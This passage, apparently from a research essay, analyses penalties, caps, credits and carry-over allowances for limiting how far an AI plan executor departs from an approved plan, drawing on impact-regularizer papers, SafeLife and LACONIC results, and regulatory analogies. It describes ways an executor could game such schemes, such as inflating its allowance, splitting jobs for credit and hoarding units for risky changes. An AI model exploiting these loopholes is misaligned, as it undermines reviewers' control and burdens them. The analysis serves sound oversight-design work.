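The penalty's advantage over the cap is 8 when harm per unit is constant, 4 when β is 0.5, and zero when β is 1. When β is 2, the cap is better by 8. The advantage depends on β because the reviewer would like the executor to respond to a surprise of θ by θ/(1 + β). When β is 1, that is 2 units up or down. The penalty produces a response of 4 units and the cap produces none, so both miss by 2 units.

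The comparison also depends on how quickly the value of further deviation falls. If each further unit is worth s less than the one before, instead of 1 less, the penalty's advantage becomes σ²(s − β)/(2s²). As s approaches zero while β stays positive, the penalty does worse and worse, because a small surprise in value then causes a huge change in deviation, as in the all-or-nothing response. The formula doesn't account for deviation being unable to fall below zero, which limits the change in that direction. Weitzman concludes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, and he expects planners who are unsure of both slopes to lean towards quantities.

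Several of his assumptions may not fit a plan executor. He treats a quantity as an order to produce an exact amount, but an executor under a cap can stop early when further deviation would have little value, so a cap can do somewhat better than the formula implies. He also assumes that the planner can't revise the instruction straight away. If the executor can ask the reviewer about each surprise with little time or effort, the choice between a fixed cap and a fixed penalty matters much less.

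More seriously, the penalty's advantage comes entirely from what the executor knows and the reviewer doesn't. Suppose harm is constant, but the executor's estimate of the first unit's value is too high by 4 half the time and too low by 4 the other half. The penalty's advantage then falls from 8 to 2. If a reviewer has no reason to think the executor judges the value of its changes well, this advantage is little reason to prefer a penalty.

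The result can also reverse if deviation is most harmful when it is most valuable, as it might be in an emergency. Suppose harm is 4 per unit when the first unit is worth 8, and 12 per unit when it is worth 16. The best amount is now 4 units in both cases. A cap of 4 gives the reviewer a net gain of 8 each time, while a penalty of 8 leads to 0 units in the first case and 8 in the second, with no net gain in either. Weitzman covers this possibility in a footnote, but it may be the usual situation for an executor whose plan has just failed.

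### Accumulating harm and thresholds

Climate change is the standard example of harm that accumulates. The damage depends on all the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and the emissions of any five or ten years are a tiny fraction of that total. Each additional tonne emitted in that period therefore does about as much damage as the last. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) reports that, for this reason, research on the subject strongly favours a tax over a fixed quantity.

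Some deviations are similar, such as filing a document outside the agreed folder structure. Each misfiled document makes a company's records slightly harder to search, but no single job adds much to the disorder. Here β is close to zero within a job, so a per-unit penalty fits, provided that the reviewer raises the rate as the disorder builds up. The argument is weaker for an executor that handles most of the company's jobs, because it could add substantially to the disorder before anyone revised the rate.

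Other harms have a threshold, such as Weitzman's example of the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Near such a point β is in effect very large, which favours a cap. Suppose the reviewer can check six changes before a product launch, and a seventh would delay the launch, adding 60 to the harm. When the first unit is worth 16, a penalty of 8 leads to 8 units and a net loss of 28.

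A penalty of 10 would stop the executor at 6 units in that case and at zero in the other, for an average gain of 15, which is better than any cap alone. But the reviewer has to know that the first unit can't be worth more than 16. If it were worth 20, the executor would make ten changes and delay the launch, and the reviewer's net gain would be 10 instead of the 54 available at six changes. A cap of 6 prevents the delay however much deviation is worth, and the reviewer can combine it with a penalty.

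Thresholds are common when other people's work depends on the plan. Weitzman describes a factory that makes specialised ball bearings for use elsewhere in the same organisation. If it makes too few, machines and materials further down the line stand idle, and the loss is far greater than the value of the missing bearings. The same can happen when several executors carry out a plan together. If one changes a file format that the others rely on, a single unit of deviation can stop all of their work. A cap suits that kind of change, and for the file format the right cap may be zero.

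Penalties become more attractive again when the harm depends on the combined deviation of several executors working in unrelated circumstances, because one executor's large deviation often coincides with another's small one. In Weitzman's formula for n similar producers with independent costs, β/n replaces β. With β at 2, the cap is better by 8 for a single executor. If four executors each do a quarter of the work, the penalty is better by 4. But if one event, such as a software outage, disrupts all four at once, their deviations rise together and the cap is better by 8.

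## Setting the scale of the penalty

To set the penalty equal to the burden of each unit, which is 8 in the example, the reviewer has to estimate that burden. A wrong estimate changes how far the executor deviates. At a rate of 4, the executor stops at 8 units, and at a rate of 12, it makes no changes. The reviewer's net gain is zero in both cases, so an error of 50% in either direction eliminates the gain of 8 that the correct rate would give.

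| Penalty per unit | Deviation, ordinary job | Net gain, ordinary job | Deviation, serious disruption | Net gain, serious disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | −24 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rate that is off by e moves the executor e units from the best amount of deviation and loses the reviewer e²/2, so small errors matter little. Rates of 7 and 9 each lose only 0.5. The formula stops applying once deviation reaches zero, so an excessive rate can lose no more than the gain that was available, which is 8 in the ordinary job and 50 in the serious disruption. A rate of zero loses 32 in both. A reviewer who expects only small improvements should therefore err towards a high rate, but the same rate can lose much more when the plan badly needs changing.

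The damage also depends on how quickly the value of further deviation falls. If each unit is worth s less than the one before, a rate that is too low by e adds e/s units and causes a loss of e²/(2s). When s is 0.1, a rate of 4 instead of 8 adds 40 units and causes a loss of 80. An error in a cap, by contrast, does more damage when the value falls quickly. If the cap is 4 units too loose, the loss is only 0.8 when s is 0.1, but 80 when s is 10.

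### Converting deviation into score

The rate also converts units of deviation into units of score. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point this out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, where they discuss penalties meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than it should. If someone rescales either the deviation or the score, a rate that was right becomes wrong.

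Suppose the developers start marking the executor's work out of 1,000 instead of 100. Every score is ten times larger, so the next unit of deviation is worth 120 − 10d. The right penalty is now 80, but if the developers keep the old rate of 8, the executor deviates by 11.2 units and the reviewer loses about 18.

If the score stays the same but the reviewer adopts Fox and colleagues' meter, which counts a replaced action as two changes, a rate of 8 charges 16 for each replacement, and the executor makes none. Multiplying the score by ten would not change how many replacements a cap of 4 allows, but switching to this meter would reduce the number from four to two, for a net gain of 6.

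The rate may also have to correct for errors in the score itself. If the score overstates the value of every unit by 2, the best amount of deviation falls from 4 units to 2, and the right rate rises from 8 to 10. Lindner and colleagues quote a similar interpretation from earlier work, in which the rate loosely expresses how strongly the designer suspects that the specified reward is wrong. This makes the right rate harder to find, since it has to account for both the burden on the reviewer and a guess about the error in the score.

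### Limiting what the executor can gain

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the objective of an AI system that should have little effect on the world as

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the system's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. This has the same form as V(d) − p·d, with μ as the rate. They want u to have an upper bound, because otherwise the system could accept a very large impact in exchange for a very large gain in u. They also want performance near the bound to be fairly easy to reach. R has no bound.

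If the score is bounded, the penalty limits deviation even when the penalty rate is imperfect. Suppose deviation can add at most M to the score and each unit of deviation is penalized by p. The executor then never deviates by more than M/p units, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain. If M is 72 and p is 8, the limit is 9 units.

With the bound, the executor that found an opportunity worth 100 − d would have stopped after about 0.7 of a unit instead of deviating by 92, because it would have reached 72 points and gained nothing by continuing. The reviewer avoids a disaster if the opportunity is an accounting error, but gives up nearly all of a net gain of 4,232 if it is genuine. A reviewer who bounds the score is therefore judging that very large apparent gains are more likely to be mistakes than windfalls.

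*Towards a New Impact Measure*, an essay on the same problem, measures impact in multiples of a small reference act, such as making one paperclip, and divides the total by N, the number of such units the designer will allow. The task score cannot exceed 1, so a plan with an impact of more than N units incurs a penalty larger than any score it could earn, and the agent does better to do nothing. A reviewer could similarly express deviation in multiples of one harmless change, such as renaming a folder. That would make the number easier to interpret, though someone would still have to decide how many units to assign to other changes, such as a new supplier.

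### Lowering the rate until the executor deviates

A designer who doesn't know the right μ can start with one so large that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system takes an action that improves u. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this procedure but warn that the range of μ that is both safe and useful may be very narrow. The system could still do nothing after a million reductions, and the next one could skip that range and make the system dangerous. Lindner and colleagues add that this can happen with any fixed step size, and that other common tuning procedures have the same problem.

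For the ordinary job in the example, the procedure is fairly safe. The reviewer gains from any rate between 4 and 12, so a step smaller than 8 can't skip that range. Halving the rate each time also works from any high starting point, because the first rate below 12 must be at least 6, which gives at most 6 units of deviation. Dividing by ten is riskier because it could take the rate from 13, where the executor makes no changes, to 1.3, where it makes 10.7 units of deviation and the reviewer loses about 14.

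Smaller steps don't help if no rate is useful, as when the reviewer can check only six of the twelve identical changes and the executor makes all of them or none. Armstrong and Levinstein think their own case may often be like this. People might report and discuss the fact that an AI system had acted at all, which could affect later AI development or economic policy. Any action would then count as a large impact, and no value of μ would permit only small ones.

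That worry is weaker for a plan executor, because it is penalized only for departing from one plan, not for every effect it has on the world. If the penalty rate is too high, the executor still carries out the approved plan instead of doing nothing. Starting with a high rate therefore does little harm as long as the plan works.

Tuning the penalty rate also can't fix a measure that gives harmful and harmless changes the same weight. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether the waste is oxygen or poison. At a high rate the system shuts the plant down, and at a low rate it may choose a reaction that produces mostly toxic waste. A plan executor has the same problem if using an unapproved supplier and correcting a delivery address each count as one unit, but the supplier adds 9 to the score and the correction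 adds 3. At any rate low enough for the executor to correct the address, it will also use the unapproved supplier.

One recommendation is to test a regularizer in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, including deliberately extreme cases. For a plan executor, this means trying the penalty rate on serious disruptions as well as ordinary jobs, since the same rate applies to both.

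### Penalty strength in SafeLife

Researchers varied the penalty rate in two early sets of experiments. Both sets penalized side effects, so they apply to plan deviation only by analogy, and both used small agents far less capable than current systems.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The levels also contained fragile green patterns that did not count towards its score. During training, the agent lost λ points for each cell that differed from its starting state, apart from those it was supposed to change. The researchers then measured how much the agent had disturbed the green patterns.

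| Rate λ | Building: share of task done | Building: side effects | Removal: share of task done | Removal: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Side effects are measured as a share of the greatest possible disturbance. Wainwright and Eckersley judged a penalty rate of 1.0 a good compromise, though they still called its safety performance quite poor. At higher rates, the agents tended towards inaction. At 1.5, building agents did about half as much of the task as they did with no penalty, and used an average of 980 of the 1,000 steps allowed, up from 499.

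The compromise didn't carry over to levels with spawners, which keep creating new cells at random. At the same rate of 1.0, agents completed only 29% of the removal task, and at 1.5 they completed 1%. The meter compared the grid with its starting state, so it charged agents for changes that the spawners had made. (It also encouraged them to destroy the new cells, an example of the trouble that a badly chosen baseline can cause.)

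No penalty rate appeared useful in levels where the agent only had to reach an exit. Without a penalty, the agent finished 64% of these levels. A rate of 0.1 cut that to 6.7% without reducing side effects. This may be partly because reaching the exit earned only one point, which the penalty for changing ten cells would cancel at that rate. The agent also had no memory and easily got stuck in loops, so the rate can't be the only cause of the poor results.

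Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used the same game but penalized each action according to how much it changed the agent's ability to achieve a randomly generated second goal, compared with doing nothing. They raised the penalty rate steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during training so that the agent would learn the task first and then learn to do it with fewer side effects. They explain that if the penalty became too large too soon, the agent would not have time to adapt and would choose inaction to avoid it.

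On the simplest building task, an agent trained with a final penalty rate of 0.1 earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with just over half its side effects. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at still higher rates it stopped moving. The researchers chose their settings on this task alone, but the same settings also reduced side effects on the three others, by about a quarter to three fifths. On one of these, the agent earned less reward than it did without a penalty. On the task with spawners, it earned 11% more than without a penalty, while agents penalized for changed cells usually earned nothing. A better measure of side effects may therefore let one rate work for more kinds of task, although the researchers tested these agents on the same levels used in training.

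This schedule runs in the opposite direction from Armstrong and Levinstein's. Raising the rate over time helps an agent learn but leaves it almost unrestrained at the beginning, which is acceptable in a simulation but might not be in a real company. *Towards a New Impact Measure* recommends the cautious direction for an advanced system, which is to start with a small impact budget, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the system is useful. It concedes that people may be tempted to keep raising the budget.

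Later work tried to avoid choosing the rate by hand. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner treats avoiding side effects as a game in which a human reveals the AI system's objective only later. Until then, the system should do well on average across the objectives the human might plausibly reveal. The likelihoods of the different objectives would then determine how strong the restraint is. A plan executor would have to estimate how likely the reviewer is to object to each change, which could be as hard as choosing a rate.

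### Rates that adjust themselves

Training adjusted the rate for Bohez and colleagues' robots and for two of the Safety Gym methods. The usual rule, applied after each batch of jobs, is

new rate = old rate + h × (average deviation − target),

where h controls the size of the adjustment and the rate never goes below zero.

With a target of 4 units, a starting rate of zero and h at 0.5, the executor first deviates by 12 units, so the rate rises to 4. It then deviates by 8, so the rate rises to 6, and the rate continues through 7 and 7.5 towards 8. If h is 3, the rate cycles from 0 to 24 to 12 and back to 0, and the executor deviates by 12, 0 and 0 units in turn. Its average deviation is exactly 4, but it never deviates by 4 in a single job.

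An adjusting rate solves half of the conversion problem. If the developers multiply the score by ten, the rate rises to 80 automatically, but the reviewer still has to choose the target, and a change in how the meter counts would still make that target wrong. The method also gives up the main advantage of a fixed penalty over a cap. If all the jobs become serious disruptions, the rate rises from 8 to 14 to bring deviation back to 4 units, and the reviewer's net gain is 32 per job instead of 50. An adjusting rate therefore suits a reviewer who knows how much deviation is tolerable on average, while a fixed rate suits one who knows the burden of each unit in points.

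### A penalty on every token

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, applied an adjusting rate to the length of language models' answers. They trained models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and wanted the mean length L to stay within a budget of B tokens. The standard version of the method scores each answer as

reward − λ·(L − B)/B.

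This objective penalizes every token, and an answer below the budget gets a negative penalty, which raises its score. Whenever λ is above zero, a shorter answer therefore scores higher than an equally correct longer one, however short both are.

In training, this caused the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to shrink to fewer than 10 tokens on average with a budget of 550 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, whose answers Hou and colleagues also shortened, collapsed similarly with a budget of 1,500 tokens.

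The training procedure may have made this worse. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the spread of the scores. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, their scores differ only in the length penalty. Dividing by the spread then cancels λ, so a tiny λ pushes towards short answers as hard as a large one. This follows from the formula, but the researchers didn't test whether it caused the collapse.

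The models recovered because the rate falls when answers are below the budget. The Qwen model finished training with 37.2% accuracy and an average of 576 tokens, almost the same as with the improved method. DeepScaleR finished with 47.4% and 3,281 tokens, more than twice its budget. The collapse is therefore evidence of unstable learning, but it doesn't prove that a charge on every token must lead to useless answers. An executor learning on real jobs would still have done them badly before recovering.

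LACONIC replaces the charge with one that is zero up to the budget:

reward − λ·max((L − B)/B, 0).

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, correct answers of 300 and 1,500 tokens now score the same. The penalty rate still adjusts after each batch according to mean length. When the mean stays below the budget, the rate falls towards zero, which leaves only the reward for correct answers. In training, mean length fell quickly and then stayed near the budget.

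The results below are averages over four sets of mathematics problems. "Ordinary training" means training for accuracy with no length penalty but the same maximum of 4,000 tokens per answer.

| Model | Training | Correct answers | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | None further | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Ordinary | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
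| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None further | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Ordinary | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 55.0% | 2,042 |
| Qwen3-8B | LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 52.2% | 1,096 |

LACONIC cut the length of DeepScaleR's answers by 52% and lost less than one point of accuracy. But ordinary training alone produced about 60% of that cut, so the maximum length accounted for much of the reduction. With LACONIC, the larger Qwen3-8B model scored 2.8 points lower than with ordinary training, which suggests that a tight budget can still reduce accuracy.

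Answer lengths also followed the budgets less closely in testing than in training. The tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer, and DeepScaleR averaged 2,462, 2,119 and 1,643 tokens on budgets of 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000. The mix of problems explains part of the excess. With a budget of 2,000, the model averaged 1,556 tokens on one of the easier sets and 3,976 on the hardest. By analogy, a penalty rate that keeps the average deviation to 4 units in training won't necessarily do so on harder jobs.

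Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping the rate fixed, with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Rate λ | Correct answers | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adjusting | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The lowest fixed rate barely shortened the answers, and the highest gave accuracy 5.5 points lower than the adjusting rate did at a similar length. Three rates are too few to show that no fixed rate would have worked. Part of the adjusting rate's advantage may also come from its gradual start, as in Turner and colleagues' schedule, rather than from a better final rate.

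The adjusting rate still requires choosing the size of each adjustment, but this seems much easier to choose. With a budget of 1,500, a tenfold range of adjustment sizes changed mean length only from 2,055 to 2,123 tokens and accuracy from 47.6% to 48.3%.

### A ceiling on the rate

An adjusting rate can climb too high if a model stays over its budget for long. LACONIC therefore imposes a ceiling, which follows from comparing two answers. A wrong answer within the budget scores 0. A correct answer of L tokens, where L is more than B, scores

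1 − λ·(L − B)/B.

The correct answer ranks higher only if this is above zero, which requires λ to be less than B/(L − B). The condition is strictest for the longest answer allowed, Lmax, so the ceiling is

B/(Lmax − B).

For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 1. At that rate a correct answer of 3,500 tokens scores 0.25. At a rate of 2 it would score −0.5, and training would favour a short wrong answer over it. (At exactly 1, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens ties with a wrong one, so strictly the rate should stay just below the ceiling.)

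A smaller budget lowers the ceiling on the penalty, to 0.6 for 1,500 tokens and about 0.33 for 1,000, so a designer who wants shorter answers must accept a weaker maximum penalty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that the method meets its budget, assuming the ceiling is high enough for it to do so. They also prove that penalizing only the excess loses at most B/Lmax of the reward available under the same average budget. With these numbers that is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy, so the experiments are much more informative about the actual loss than the guarantee is.

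The same reasoning applies to an executor that is penalized only for deviation above its allowance. Suppose a finished job is worth 40, the allowance is 10 units, and no job needs more than 30. The penalty rate on the excess must stay below 40/(30 − 10), or 2 per unit. Otherwise the executor could score at least as well by abandoning a 30-unit job within its allowance as by finishing it.

### When a penalty on the excess reproduces a cap

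With a penalty of k on each unit above the allowance, the executor maximises

V(d) − k·max(d − B, 0).

Let V* be its best score within the allowance. It has no reason to exceed B if, for every d above B,

V(d) − V* ≤ k·(d − B).

In words, k must be at least as large as the greatest average gain per unit of excess. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, because it gives the same best score as the cap, and if k is strictly larger than this threshold, exceeding B always lowers the score. With steadily diminishing returns the threshold is simply the shadow price. In the example it is 8 for a cap of 4 and 2 for a cap of 10. (Jiang and colleagues' penalty could be as low as 0.2 at a cap of 10 because it charges an overrunning job for all of its units, including the first ten.)

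With an exact penalty, only a rate that is too low causes a problem. If the allowance is 4, the executor stops at 4 units whether k is 8, 80 or 800, so a reviewer who is sure of the allowance but not of the burden per unit can choose a high k. With an ordinary per-unit penalty, by contrast, raising the rate from 8 to 12 ended all deviation.

The threshold can still be high, such as 90 for the opportunity worth 100 − d at an allowance of 10. It also rises when changes are large and indivisible. For example, switching to each of two new suppliers might use 6 units and add 60 to the score, or 10 per unit. With an allowance of 11, making both switches exceeds it by only one unit, so k must be at least 60 to prevent the second switch.

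The penalty must also rise steeply as soon as the executor exceeds its allowance. Squaring the excess, as many designers would, makes the penalty tiny for the first fraction of a unit, so it never quite reproduces a cap that is restraining the executor. With an allowance of 4 and a penalty of 4(d − 4)², the executor stops at about 4.9 units. Multiplying that penalty by ten brings the stopping point down to 4.1.

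A very high k also has drawbacks. Like a zeroed reward, it makes an executor with a noisy meter keep well below the allowance. When k is 800, an accidental overrun of a tenth of a unit lowers the score by 80, which is more than deviation could add in the ordinary job. A steep penalty can also teach an agent to give up, which LACONIC's ceiling is meant to prevent.

That ceiling can rule out an exact penalty. If the shortest correct answer to a question takes 2,100 tokens and the budget is 2,000, λ must be at least 20 to deter it, but the ceiling is 1. Below the ceiling, a correct answer is worth giving however long it is, so LACONIC can limit the average length but not the length of each answer. A reviewer has to decide whether finishing the job or staying within the allowance matters more for a plan. If the allowance is there to save checking time, a finished job that overruns it is probably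 better than an abandoned one, and the rate should stay below the ceiling. If exceeding the allowance means paying a supplier nobody approved, abandoning the job is better, and the rate has to be high enough to make the executor do so.

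## Credit for unspent allowance

A credit pays the executor c for each unit of its allowance that it leaves unused. Multiplying out the score gives

V(d) + c·(B − d) = V(d) − c·d + c·B.

The right-hand side is the score under a penalty of c per unit, plus c·B. When the allowance is fixed, c·B is the same for every choice of d, so it can't change which choice scores highest. Within the allowance, the executor therefore behaves as it would under the penalty. With an allowance of 10 and a rate of 8, it makes 4 units of deviation under either the credit or the penalty.

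| Deviation d | Score with a penalty of 8 | Score with a credit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 6 | 86 |
| 4 | 8 | 88 |
| 6 | 6 | 86 |
| 10 | −10 | 70 |

Within the allowance, a credit deters deviation as much as an equal penalty does. In the ordinary job, for example, a credit of 12 stops all deviation, and so does a penalty of 12. The two objectives differ only beyond the allowance, which the executor may not exceed under the credit formula. Offered the opportunity worth 100 − d, the executor would deviate by 92 units under the penalty and by 10 under the credit. Adding a cap of 10 to the penalty would remove that difference.

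The equivalence also holds in the kind of training that Liu, Zhao and colleagues used for LACONIC. The formula that penalized every token differed from a credit for unused ones only by a constant, and subtracting each group's average score cancelled that constant. Crediting unused tokens therefore risks the same collapse to very short answers that occurred with the penalty.

### An allowance the executor can influence

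The constant matters once the executor's actions can change it. With a credit of 8, the executor's best score is 8B + 8 for any allowance of at least 4 units. Raising the allowance from 10 to 20 increases that score by 80, although the executor still deviates by 4 units. The same increase adds only 2 points under a hard cap and nothing under a per-unit penalty. A credit therefore gives the executor by far the strongest reason to request a larger allowance than it needs.

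An honest executor also gains if the reviewer sets the allowance too high by mistake. If the credit is only part of a training score, the extra points don't directly harm the reviewer, but they make an executor with a generous allowance look better than an equally good one with a tight allowance. If the credit is money, the reviewer pays the executor for restraint it didn't exercise.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, runs a scheme of this kind. It sets each company that operates power lines or gas pipes a spending allowance covering several years, and the company and its customers share any underspend or overspend. In *The RIIO EDI Review*, the University of Exeter gives the example of an electricity company that could keep 70% of an underspend. If it delivered everything required for £6,679 million instead of the agreed £7,479 million, it would earn £560 million before tax and customers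 would get £240 million. But if the allowance had been set £800 million too high, the company would earn the same £560 million for spending what it would have spent anyway.

The National Audit Office's *Electricity networks* (2020) examines Ofgem's first eight-year settlements, which let companies keep roughly half of any underspend. Local distribution companies expected to spend 3% less than their allowances on average, and long-distance transmission companies 16% less. Those savings would earn the electricity companies £1,380 million, or 1.2 percentage points of an average return of 9.2%. The companies also met almost all their performance targets, so they don't seem to have saved the money by neglecting the service. But the National Audit Office concluded that the targets had been too low and the budgets too high.

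*Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which the consultancy CEPA wrote for Ofgem, identifies the sources of the underspending. Gas distribution companies expected to underspend by about £2.1 billion, nearly £1.4 billion of it on replacing iron mains. The safety regulator had given them more discretion over that work, but Ofgem had based the allowance on the older and more expensive approach. Electricity transmission companies expected to underspend by £1.7 billion. About £1.1 billion of that was in National Grid's capital spending, where Ofgem had not tied the allowance closely enough to results. Some savings came from events outside the companies' control, such as low growth in input prices and the delay or cancellation of power stations that would have needed new connections.

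The mains and the National Grid spending together account for about two thirds of the £3.8 billion. Some of that saving may still have been earned, because the companies may have worked more efficiently in those areas too. CEPA found signs of real improvement across the industry, but said it could not cleanly separate efficiency from forecasting errors and the companies' better information. It also had at most four years of results and relied on the companies' forecasts for the rest.

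In 2019 Ofgem gave a rule of thumb, quoted by Jamasb (2020), for returns that fall well outside expectations across a whole sector. The more likely causes are poor calibration, forecasting errors or companies exploiting what they know and the regulator doesn't. A reviewer could apply the same reasoning to executors. If every executor leaves most of its allowance unused on every plan, the allowances are probably too high. If only one executor does so on similar plans, and its results are as good as the others', restraint is a better explanation.

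For the next settlements, Ofgem proposed to raise the customers' share of savings from 30–55% to 50–85%, which lowers c. This makes an excessive allowance less profitable but weakens the incentive to save. In the example, halving the credit to 4 halves the payment for each surplus unit and doubles the executor's deviation from 4 units to 8. Ofgem has kept the scheme. The consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that Ofgem's latest decisions retain sharing factors of 39% for gas transmission and 50% for gas distribution, and expose electricity transmission companies to a larger share of overspends and underspends than Ofgem first proposed.

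### A choice of plans

With a credit of 8 points per unspent unit and an allowance of 10 units, the executor starts every new plan with 80 points. This has no effect if the reviewer assigns the plans, but an executor that can choose them may take on work that isn't worth doing.

Suppose that finishing a job is worth 20 but requires 5 units of deviation, which place a burden of 40 on the reviewer. Under a penalty of 8 per unit, the executor would score −20 and rightly turn the job down. With an allowance of 10 units and a credit of 8 for each unused one, it would score 20 plus 40 for the five unused units, so it would accept the job and the reviewer would lose 20. The executor could also earn another 80 by splitting the job into two plans with an allowance of 10 each. A reviewer can prevent the splitting by setting one allowance for the whole workload, regardless of the number of plans.

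### Carrying unused units forward

A reviewer can let the executor add unused units to the allowance for its next plan instead of awarding points for them. A carried unit is worth only what the executor can gain by using it later. If there is no later plan, or if later plans already have more allowance than they need, the unit is worthless and the executor treats its allowance as an ordinary cap.

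Suppose the executor has an ordinary job now and a second job to come, each with an allowance of 10. The second job is equally likely to be ordinary or to involve the serious disruption, in which the next unit is worth 18 − d. If the executor carries s units forward, the last of them would have been worth 2 + s in the present job. In the second job it will be worth 2 − s if the job is ordinary or 8 − s if it is disrupted, which averages 5 − s. Since 2 + s equals 5 − s when s is 1.5, the executor uses 8.5 units now.

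At that point the executor is treating each unit as if it carried a penalty of 3.5, less than half the burden on the reviewer. That figure depends entirely on what the executor expects to need later. If it knew that the next job would also be ordinary, it would carry nothing forward and use all 10 units in each job. With a credit in points, it would use only 4 units in every ordinary job.

Carrying units forward also postpones deviation more than it reduces it. In this example, the executor uses all 20 units over the two jobs whichever kind of job comes next, but it can use more of them on the job where they are worth most. This resembles an average limit, except that the executor can't borrow from later jobs. If it knows that an ordinary job will come before a serious one, it uses 7 units and then 13. If the serious job comes first, it can use only 10 on each.

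Saved units can also build up. Under a cap of 10 units per plan, an executor that leaves 2 unused in each of 50 plans saves 100 and can deviate by 110 in the next plan. If a faulty cost estimate then makes worthless changes look valuable, the reviewer could lose 880 instead of 80. The saved units may also not be comparable with the ones the executor uses. If the meter counts changing a folder and replacing a supplier as one unit each, the executor could save units by leaving folders alone and use them to replace suppliers. A reviewer who allows carry-over therefore needs to cap the reserve as well as each plan. With the reserve capped at 5 units, no plan could deviate by more than 15.

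### Expiring budgets in the US government

US federal agencies usually have to commit their discretionary funds by the end of the fiscal year or return them. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) models an agency that is unsure what it will need later in the year. The agency holds money back early as a precaution, then spends whatever remains because returned money has no value to it. The model predicts that spending will surge and its quality will fall at the end of the year.

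To test this, they used records of 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. The surge was larger for office equipment, building repairs and information technology, where agencies have more freedom over timing. It was small for fuel, which they can't legally buy for the next year.

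The evidence on quality comes from 686 large information technology projects with planned spending of $130 billion. A government website rated each project from 0 to 10, combining scores for cost and schedule with an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. Of the money committed in the last week of the year, 48.7% went to projects rated below 4, compared with 8.6% in the rest of the year. A few very large projects explain much of that gap. When projects are counted instead of dollars, the shares are 10.6% and 5.7%. With controls for the year, the agency and the type of project, last-week spending still went to projects rated about one point lower.

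The lower ratings came from the officers' assessments; differences in the cost and schedule scores were not statistically significant. An officer might mark down a project because it started in a rush. To check for this bias, Liebman and Mahoney compared officers who had been at their agency for more than three years with newer ones, who were less likely to remember when a project began. The drop in ratings was similar in both groups.

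The Department of Justice had a way to avoid the rush. In 1992 it gained authority to move unused money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund for information technology and related projects, where the money remained available for up to five years.

| Share of spending in the last week of the year | Information technology | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
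| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, the last-week share was 3.6 percentage points higher for information technology than for everything else. At the Department of Justice it was 5.9 points lower, a difference of 9.5 points between the two comparisons. Because the department's other spending surged much as it did elsewhere, a generally more careful culture is an unlikely explanation. But the usable data begin twelve years after the department gained its authority, so they can't show whether its spending changed when the rule did. The evidence on quality is very thin, since only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week. (It had the highest rating of the 15.)

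The case supports the claim that carry-over weakens the urge to use up an expiring allowance. Applying it to plan executors requires treating deviation like money and software like civil servants. The carry-over also had a ceiling and an expiry date, so the case doesn't support letting an executor build up an unlimited reserve.

Liebman and Mahoney also fitted a version of their model to the spending data to estimate how much carry-over is needed. Letting agencies use leftover money for one extra month gave 41% of the benefit of unlimited carry-over, two months gave 66% and four months gave 90%. If the same holds for deviation, a reviewer could let unused units last for one or two more plans and get much of the benefit without allowing a large reserve. The model also supports the point that carried money must be spendable, because an agency never carries anything forward if Congress cuts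 its next budget by the same amount.

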